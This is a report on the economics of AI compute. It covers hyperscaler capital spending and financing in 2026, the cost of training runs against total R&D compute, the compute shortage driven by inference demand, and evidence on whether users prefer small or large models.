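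Google has already signed contracts for much of its future spending. At the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. Some of these agreements cover energy and inventory as well as computing infrastructure, and they run for several years. Even so, they would make it hard for Google to cut spending suddenly if its managers became less confident.

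Between July and October, Microsoft lowered its expected spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, the only one of the four to make a cut. Its third-quarter capex was also below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said this was because other companies delivered capacity late. She added that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

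Microsoft's 30% growth figure includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, which made up a smaller share of the total than before. Cash capital spending, which excludes these leases, more than doubled to $39.4 billion, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*, though some of that increase came from the timing of payments.

Microsoft also shifted its spending toward chips and other short-lived equipment. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, reports that these made up about 75% of capex in the third quarter, up from 50% a year earlier. On those figures, spending on short-lived equipment nearly doubled, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell by about a third. 财联社 saw this as a preference for equipment that can earn money quickly. Late building deliveries could also explain the fall, because a lease normally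 enters the accounts only when the building is available. If long-lived spending stayed low after the buildings were delivered, that would be better evidence that Microsoft had become cautious about the more distant future.

### Spending more than they earn

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for new data centres with the cash their businesses produced. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the cash a business produces before capex. Free cash flow is what is left after capex, so their combined free cash flow would turn negative.

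In the third quarter, three of Epoch AI's five companies (Amazon, Google and Meta) spent more than their operations produced, so their free cash flow was negative. Google's was minus $9.1 billion, though an antitrust fine and a large purchase of inventory also reduced it. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year, which begins in December 2027. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

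Fitzgerald puts the four largest companies' combined free cash flow for the twelve months to September at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The companies were giving up most of their spare cash to build data centres, which is hard to reconcile with a growing reluctance to spend. With less spare cash, they will depend more on lenders and shareholders to fund further increases.

Shareholders have started to object to the spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value the day after it published its October results, and Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its own. Microsoft's shares rose about 4%. Investors were also reacting to a slowdown in Google's search business and to missed revenue forecasts at both Alphabet and Amazon. Microsoft's lower capital spending probably helped its shares, and 罗 suggests that it eased fears that spending would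 keep rising.

The rise in Oracle's shares was a clearer signal. They rose by as much as 13% after the company told investors on 28 October that it expected capex to fall and free cash flow to exceed $30 billion in its 2029 financial year, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing before its 2030 financial year.

Of these companies, Oracle has come closest to announcing a future spending cut. The reduction would start no earlier than June 2028, and Oracle expects revenue to keep growing quickly. Even this plan does not clearly show that Oracle has become less willing to invest in AI, because a company can also reduce capex once it has finished building the capacity it needs.

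Some fund managers would like hyperscalers to stop increasing their capex. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) quotes one who thinks this would be "a relief for hyperscalers". Alberto Conca, the chief investment officer of LFG+ZEST, expects companies to become more disciplined because capex is using up nearly all their cash flow. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has so far resisted that pressure. He told analysts in October that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that the company could pay for its plans.

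### Trouble with building and borrowing

The research firm SemiAnalysis counts delays to 5.8 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so the delayed capacity would cost about $220 billion. Companies may still spend that money, but later than planned.

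The causes vary by site. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, cites the availability of electricity, permits and skilled workers. Local opposition has also grown. In July, New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new data centres, with a one-year moratorium, and the research firm Empirical estimated that about 70% of US projects faced some resistance.

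Borrowing also became harder that year. In February, investors offered to buy nearly five times as many bonds as large technology companies were selling, but by July the ratio was below two. Masoni cites these figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo. Parekh (2026) reports in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. This 80% drop may exaggerate the change because either month could be unusual, but demand for technology companies' bonds also fell.

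This matters because the industry had planned to borrow heavily. In June, JPMorgan raised its forecast of AI and data-centre spending by 2030 to about $5.5 trillion and expected $4.1 trillion of that to come from debt, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). If lenders provide much less, companies will have to fund more of it themselves or build more slowly.

Neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips, are the most exposed. They must buy chips before they can collect rent, and have no advertising or software business to pay for the purchases. But they can still raise money. In December, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in its shares, after investing $1 billion in April, as 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reports.

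Prices help distinguish these obstacles from weak demand. If developers no longer wanted to pay for more computing, chips would stand idle and rents would fall. In autumn 2026, chips were in heavy use and rents were rising. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Oracle was using 97.9% of its GPU capacity and renewing expired contracts at prices 20% higher. At CoreWeave, prices for chips from Nvidia's two older generations, which include the A100 and the H100, rose by 30–50% in a single quarter, although chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age.

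CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". It had about $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, roughly ten times what it expected to earn in 2026. Companies that sell computing capacity have an interest in describing demand as strong, and contracted revenue depends on customers being able to pay. However, Anthropic's accounts provide evidence from a buyer, including evidence of unusually high prices for short-term capacity.

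Companies were paying more partly because they were receiving more hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPUs.

### What analysts expect

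Most forecasters expect capex to keep growing, but they disagree widely about how fast. In July, the bank UBS predicted that hyperscalers would spend $673 billion in 2026, about $840 billion in 2027 (up 25%) and about $890 billion in 2028 (up 6%). The annual increase would shrink from about $290 billion in 2026 to $170 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2028.

TrendForce, which follows the electronics industry, is much more optimistic. It expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

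Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, lowered its forecasts in December. It now expects neoclouds to spend $754.8 billion between 2027 and 2030, about 40% less than the $1.27 trillion it previously expected, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026).

| Forecaster | Companies covered | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | 76% | 25% | 6% |
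| TrendForce, October | Nine cloud companies | 106% | 60% | |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | | About 40% | High single digits |

The December cut was large for neoclouds but small for the industry. It removes about $130 billion a year, while the four largest hyperscalers alone may spend $1 trillion in 2027. Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%.

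Its analysts mainly blamed difficulty with construction, financing and permits (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). One of them, Vasu Kasibhotla, expects trouble raising money and delivering capacity to hold neoclouds back until 2030. For the hyperscalers, part of the reason was a push for tighter control of data-centre construction after the US elections in November. These are mostly limits on what companies can do.

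Forecasts of AI spending have also been too low before. Analysts raised their forecasts of 2027 capex for the 14 largest listed data-centre developers by 56% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to BNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed*. By October, the four largest companies expected to spend $47 billion to $67 billion more in 2026 than UBS had forecast, although UBS may have counted capex differently. This record is a good reason to doubt the exact figures for 2027 and 2028, but a weaker reason to dismiss the slowdown, because the earlier forecasts came before lenders became more cautious.

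SemiAnalysis attributes its own lower forecast to tighter financing, construction delays and slower revenue growth at leading AI developers. The slower revenue growth could eventually make companies less willing to spend. Anthropic's accounts show a similar slowdown, with quarterly revenue rising by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third. Over the same two quarters, the increase in its quarterly computing bill roughly doubled, from about $2.2 billion to $4.3 billion. Some of that extra cost should disappear when Anthropic replaces its short-term capacity. If revenue growth kept slowing after that, developers would have a commercial reason to spend less, even if they could borrow easily.

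## Where does the computing power go if not into larger training runs?

Most of the computing power goes into experiments and serving customers. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. Its largest training run grew about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 very likely used less computing power than GPT-4.5. The total could grow faster than the largest runs because a final training run uses only a small part of a developer's computing power, and because the cost of answering users' requests rose faster than the cost of research.

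### What one run costs

Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published estimate, cost about $490 million. Epoch AI calculated that figure in two ways. It multiplied the run's estimated 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and it separately added the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, but they rely on the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from xAI's often vague public statements. An error in that estimate would affect both results.

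Older figures for training costs can be confusing because they count different things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts GPT-4 at $40 million and Gemini Ultra at $30 million, although the usual figure for GPT-4 is $100 million. Its figures cover only energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. Buying GPT-4's hardware would have cost about $800 million, or 20 times the cost of the run. The run cost much less because the owner can use the hardware again afterwards.

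The cost of the most expensive known training run rose from $40 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for Grok 4, or 2.9× per year. If GPT-4 instead cost $100 million, the figure usually given, the growth was about 2× per year. The paper's long-run trend of 2.4× per year lies between the two. At that rate, the first billion-dollar run would come by the start of 2027.

GPT-6 Astra may have reached that point early. Its 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips have about the same peak speed as 250,000 H100s. Running that many H100s for three to six months at $2 an hour each would cost $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. OpenAI has not published the cost, and the newer chips probably do the same work for less.

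### How small a share that is

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $500 million of it to the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that $500 million. Epoch AI assumed that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, so the final runs' share of R&D compute spending, about 10%, could be off by a factor of two or more.

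The $5 billion estimate of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 is also uncertain. Press reports put OpenAI's costs at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was one year's share of spending that OpenAI was writing off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If OpenAI was using four years, its R&D compute spending was $7 billion, and the final training runs took about 7% of it.

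OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and a run as expensive as Grok 4's would have taken about 5% of that. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 goes to R&D compute, Astra's run took between 4% and 9% of the R&D total. On that assumption, even a run that cost several times as much as GPT-4.5's would have taken about the same share of R&D compute as before, or a smaller one.

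Researchers used to think the final training run took a much larger share of compute. In 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, so the final run made up at least a quarter of the total. OpenAI's figures imply that the total is about ten times the final run. Some of that difference may be a real change, but the older range covered the development of a single model, while OpenAI's total includes basic research and models it never released.

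Denain and Wu compared a year of R&D compute spending at two smaller developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. Training those models came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, but that share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with that expectation, but Z.ai's share is not.

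Epoch AI has also broken down the total costs of Anthropic and the two Chinese companies. The table adds its estimate for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and other costs | | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
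| R&D compute per dollar of inference | $2.80 | $1.50 | $3.70 | $20 |

The Chinese figures come from stock-market prospectuses. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, which put training spending at $4.1 billion, revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40%. The other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, should be roughly what Anthropic spent on inference.

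Anthropic's later accounts support the combined $6.8 billion. Its computing and infrastructure cost $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $4.4 billion in the first nine months. To reach $6.8 billion, it would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is between the roughly $2.1 billion it spent in the quarter before and the $3.4 billion it spent in the quarter after. The accounts can't be used to check Epoch AI's split between R&D and inference.

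### What the rest of R&D compute pays for

Before a large run, developers test ideas on smaller models, then do trial runs at increasing scale to find problems while they are still easy to fix. Many of these experiments fail, and some produce complete models that developers never release. This work takes more computing power as the final models grow, because a test has to be fairly large to show how a method will behave at full size.

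Reinforcement learning adds to the cost of both experiments and the final training run. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute for it in Grok 4 as in Grok 3. Reinforcement learning also gets less computation out of each dollar than pre-training does, because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which keeps chips less busy. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and considerably less in reinforcement learning. A developer that moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore spend the same amount on a run and end up with fewer FLOP.

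Generating synthetic data can take more computation than training on it. When the generating model and the model being trained are the same size, generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on it, but developers discard much of what their models write. If a developer keeps one worked solution in ten, generating the data takes more than three times as much computation as one pass of training on the solutions kept.

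AI agents that carry out research are a newer use of computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A research agent uses compute for its own reasoning and for every experiment it starts, so a laboratory with thousands of agents could run far more experiments than its human staff could plan.

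It is unclear how much compute the agents use, partly because their work is inference done for R&D and could be counted as either. Meta's usage gives some idea of the volume inside a large company. Its 85,000 employees, most of whom do not do AI research, used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each.

### Customers took most of the increase

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024 and a reported $16 billion in 2025. R&D's share of that spending fell from nearly three-quarters to about half, according to Epoch AI. On those figures, spending on inference rose from $1.8 billion to $7–8 billion, which accounted for about 60% of the overall increase.

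A developer that is short of chips gives up sales when it uses them for training. In 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on inference. At that rate, a training run that uses $500 million of computing time would cost the company more than $800 million in revenue if customers would have used all of that time. The company has to weigh that loss against what the better model will earn later.

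AI chips were in short supply by 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about 10× per year, while the world's capacity to supply them, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3–4×. Processing a prompt, which chips do all at once, takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer one token at a time depends more on memory speed. The supply estimate therefore uses the growth of both across the world's AI chips. Total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4× per year and total memory speed 4.1×, so arithmetic speed limits supply in the long run.

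Long prompts use up computing capacity quickly. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens Nvidia's large Blackwell systems could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. These systems make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

| Length of the prompt | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
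| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated that demand could be 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could easily meet that demand if people only asked short questions, but might fall far short if most of it came from programming agents that read large amounts of code.

The demand figure is the weaker half of the comparison. It rests mainly on the number of tokens processed, which rose about tenfold in a year both at Google and across all providers. But companies served those tokens, so supply must have kept up, probably in large part through smaller and more efficient models. The figures also mix cheap tokens with expensive ones. They show that use is growing extremely fast, but not how many requests went unanswered.

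Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Developers also took usage limits and blocks on outside tools as signs of a shortage, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

The capacity to run agents has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May. In November, Epoch AI reported that this capacity had risen 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6×. If demand is still growing 10× per year, a 4.6× increase is less than half of what customers want.

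### How quickly could final runs grow?

The leading developers already have enough chips for much larger runs. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each one used in December 2025, for research and customers combined. The last column shows how long each developer would take to match the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 if it put all of that computing power into one run at 40% of peak speed.

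| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Time to match Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 12 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 15 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 24 days |

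The figure for OpenAI is among the more reliable ones, because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres and Epoch AI only had to convert that into a number of chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's computing power goes to the AI laboratory.

As OpenAI has grown, it seems to have used a smaller share of its chips for its largest training run. It had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and nearly 400,000 a year later, so it had perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was in training. GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000, or 20–50%. Astra used 250,000, about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the start of 2026, and OpenAI's capacity has grown since.

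A developer could therefore enlarge its next training run without buying more computing power. If final runs take 10% of its R&D compute, raising that share to 30% would triple their size and cut the compute for all other R&D by 22%. For this reason, Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the growth of training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

Not all of a developer's computing can move this easily. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may have no control over the chips that serve such customers, in which case it cannot use them for research. A developer's chips can also be of several kinds and spread across many sites. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic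 plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, whether from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. The software helps with many separate jobs, but it does not combine scattered chips into one large cluster.

Capital spending is therefore poor evidence for or against growth in training runs, especially since much of the hardware has other uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its own to choose posts and advertisements, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

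However, a developer can gain from reallocation only once. Raising the share of R&D compute used for final runs from 10% to 30% would sustain growth of 5× per year for about eight months. Even if a company stopped all experiments and used every R&D chip for final runs, the tenfold increase would sustain that growth for only about 17 months.

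## Do users prefer smaller models?

People who download free models still mostly choose small ones, as Lohn found in 2023. Customers who pay by usage have instead spent heavily on more capable models. When large bills led them to cut costs in 2026, the cheaper models they switched to were often not small.

### What people download

Lohn counted downloads from Hugging Face in July 2023. The two most popular language models had 110 million and 561 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the largest models, and each was downloaded more than 40 million times a month. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA was downloaded 25 times as often as the 65-billion-parameter version, although the larger version was more capable.

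The LLaMA comparison is better evidence because both versions do the same job. The 110-million-parameter size matches BERT, a 2018 Google model that turns text into numbers for searching and sorting and cannot hold a conversation. Downloading BERT to build a search engine therefore doesn't show a preference for a smaller chatbot over a larger one.

Lohn also pointed out that the site did not include the most capable models, which were proprietary, so the counts may underrepresent users who need the best performance. For example, anyone who wanted to use GPT-4 in 2023 had to pay OpenAI, and the counts do not include that use.

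Two years later, the top of the list was much the same. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) reports that the most downloaded language models on 30 September 2025 were GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and OPT-125M, with 125 million. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and OPT-125M from 2022, and few people would choose either for serious work today. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads OPT-125M as part of its own software tests. Below those two models, the list had changed. Seven of the ten models had at least a billion parameters, Lohn's rough line between small and large, and two had 20 billion or more.

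Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. To reduce the effect of automatic downloads, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten people each download one model. In the first year, nine choose a model with 0.4 billion parameters and one chooses a model with 4 billion, so the mean is 0.76 billion and the median is 0.4 billion. In the second year, the nine make the same choice, but the tenth person chooses a model with 200 billion parameters. The mean rises to about 20 billion, while the median stays at 0.4 billion.

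Something similar seems to have happened on Hugging Face. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, received 2.8% of the downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. Multiplying these gives 19 billion parameters, so this one model could account for nearly the whole mean. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a minority of users with powerful hardware moved to very large models while most users' computing resources grew only modestly. But their median is weak evidence about chatbots, because the data also cover models for images, sound and search, and text generation made up only a fifth of downloads in 2025.

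In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading text-generating models released since ChatGPT. They found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. Those with 7 to 9 billion accounted for 33.8%, the largest share of any size class. The table adds up their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each class, as of May 2026.

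| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Its downloads | Top ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 299 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 207 million | 844 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152 million | 650 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 276 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22 million | 87 million |
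| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 78 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 119 million |

Small models still get far more downloads than large ones, but downloads do not fall steadily with size. The top ten models above 250 billion parameters had more downloads than the top ten in either of the next two smaller size classes. People who can run a very large model seem to want one of the best.

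The same lists make it possible to repeat Lohn's LLaMA comparison with newer families.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Downloads of the smaller per download of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, July 2023 | 7 billion | 65 billion | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 72 billion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 70 billion | 7 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 120 billion | 1.8 |

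The smaller model is more popular in every pair, though by a smaller margin in the two families at the bottom. The ratios are only roughly comparable because the newer ones cover each model's whole life, while Lohn's is a snapshot from 2023. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, are also closer in size than the other pairs.

### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

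In Lambert and Brand's data, each request for a model's files counts as a download, including repeated requests from automated tests. They report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because programmers often load small models in testing. Download counts therefore overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones, which a company can download once, store, and use to answer millions of requests.

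Download counts don't match usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded 942 million times by March 2026, while DeepSeek's had reached 128 million downloads in January. But between November 2024 and November 2025, OpenRouter's customers ran 14.4 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's models and only 5.6 trillion through Qwen's. Most of Qwen's downloads are of small models, while DeepSeek is strongest among the very largest. Within about a month of its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, accounted for 27% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's leading open models, without a matching number of downloads.

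*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed the OpenRouter data in more detail. They sorted open models into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). Small models lost share to both other groups over the year, even though developers kept releasing new ones. Customers hardly used medium models until November 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a model for programming. Several competitors followed, and customers adopted them too.

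This is evidence against a general preference for small models, but it has a serious gap. OpenRouter's data doesn't include models that people run on their own computers, and small models are the easiest to run that way. Aubakirova and colleagues accept that total use of small models may have grown even while their share on the platform fell.

The data also measure tokens, not people or tasks. Programming made up more than half of all tokens by late 2025, and a programming request often includes more than 20,000 tokens of existing code. One programmer with a large project can account for more tokens than many people who ask short questions. The size classes also cover only open models, which handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Most of the rest went to proprietary models whose developers do not publish model sizes.

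### What paying customers choose

Developers keep the sizes of proprietary models secret, so price is the nearest substitute. Larger models generally cost more to run, but price is an imperfect measure of size because developers also set it to cover research, earn a profit or win customers. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated what OpenRouter's customers paid for each model after discounts for text that the model had already processed. The table shows their usage figures for eight models relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most used of the eight.

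| Model | Average price paid per million tokens | Use compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 1/2,800 |
| GPT-4 | $34.07 | 1/2,200 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 1/9,100 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | $0.04 | 1/8,300 |

Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one and a half times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, although it cost 13 times more. They hardly used the two cheapest or the two most expensive models on the list. GPT-5 Pro was new at the time, so its figure may understate later demand. The researchers picked these models to illustrate different parts of the market, but price also had little connection to use across all models. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use.

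That does not mean customers ignore price, because the calculation compares different models, and the more expensive ones are usually better, which hides part of the effect of their price. Measuring how customers respond to price alone would require changing the price of the same model and seeing how demand for it changes.

GPT-4.5 came close to such a test for an expensive model. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for it, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo*. When OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, which software developers use to build models into their own products, it offered them GPT-4.1 for $2 and $8. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 90 cents with GPT-4.5 and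 2.8 cents with GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1, the cheaper model, was better at some of the work developers cared about most. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that it solved 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, while GPT-4.5 solved 38%. GPT-4.5 was better at following difficult instructions (54% to 49%) and answering graduate-level science questions (70% to 66%), but few developers would pay more than 30 times as much for gains like these.

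Some developers missed GPT-4.5. In a 2025 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one wrote that GPT-4.1 was far behind GPT-4.5 in their own tests and guessed that "size matters". Another was sorry to lose the model but had hesitated to use it because of the cost. AIN.UA's *OpenAI has introduced a new set of GPT-4.1 models* (2025) reports that OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 available in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. Unlike developers, these subscribers did not pay for each token.

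Surveys from that period also found that performance had come to matter more than price. According to a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), 44% of organisations in 2024 gave price as a reason for moving to a new model and 42% gave performance. The heise article *Changing of the guard* reports that by mid-2025, 61% named performance and 36% named price in Menlo's next survey. Menlo also found that when prices fell, customers moved to the newest model instead of saving money by staying with an older one. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.

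Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if businesses believe that expensive models are worth the money. Its example also shows that the "best" model need not be the largest. Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range, below the larger Opus models. In 2025, many customers who wanted a very capable model were satisfied with one a step below the largest.

### When the bills grew in 2026

By 2026, many businesses had moved up to Opus. In *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, complained that many users chose Opus for everything, even writing emails. Some technology companies had encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, by ranking employees on their use of AI.

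Wang said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month, and gave the example of a business with 20,000 software developers who each use $200 of AI a month, for a total of $4 million. If that bill doubled every two months, it would reach $32 million a month after half a year. The businesses that use AI most heavily were spending about $7,500 per employee per month, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month.

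These were extreme cases. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies paid less than $75 a month on average for each employee who used Anthropic's business service for work other than programming. At that price, most companies have little reason to worry about which model someone uses to write an email. The pressure to save money is mainly on programming and on agents that run unsupervised for a long time.

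One common response is model routing, which sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. Suppose a business pays $2 per million tokens for its main model and can send 80% of its tokens to another that costs $0.15. Its average price falls by 74%, to $0.52. The expensive model still accounts for 77% of its spending, but that model's developer earns 80% less from this customer than before. Widespread routing would therefore make large models harder for developers to fund, even if every customer still needed them for the hardest work.

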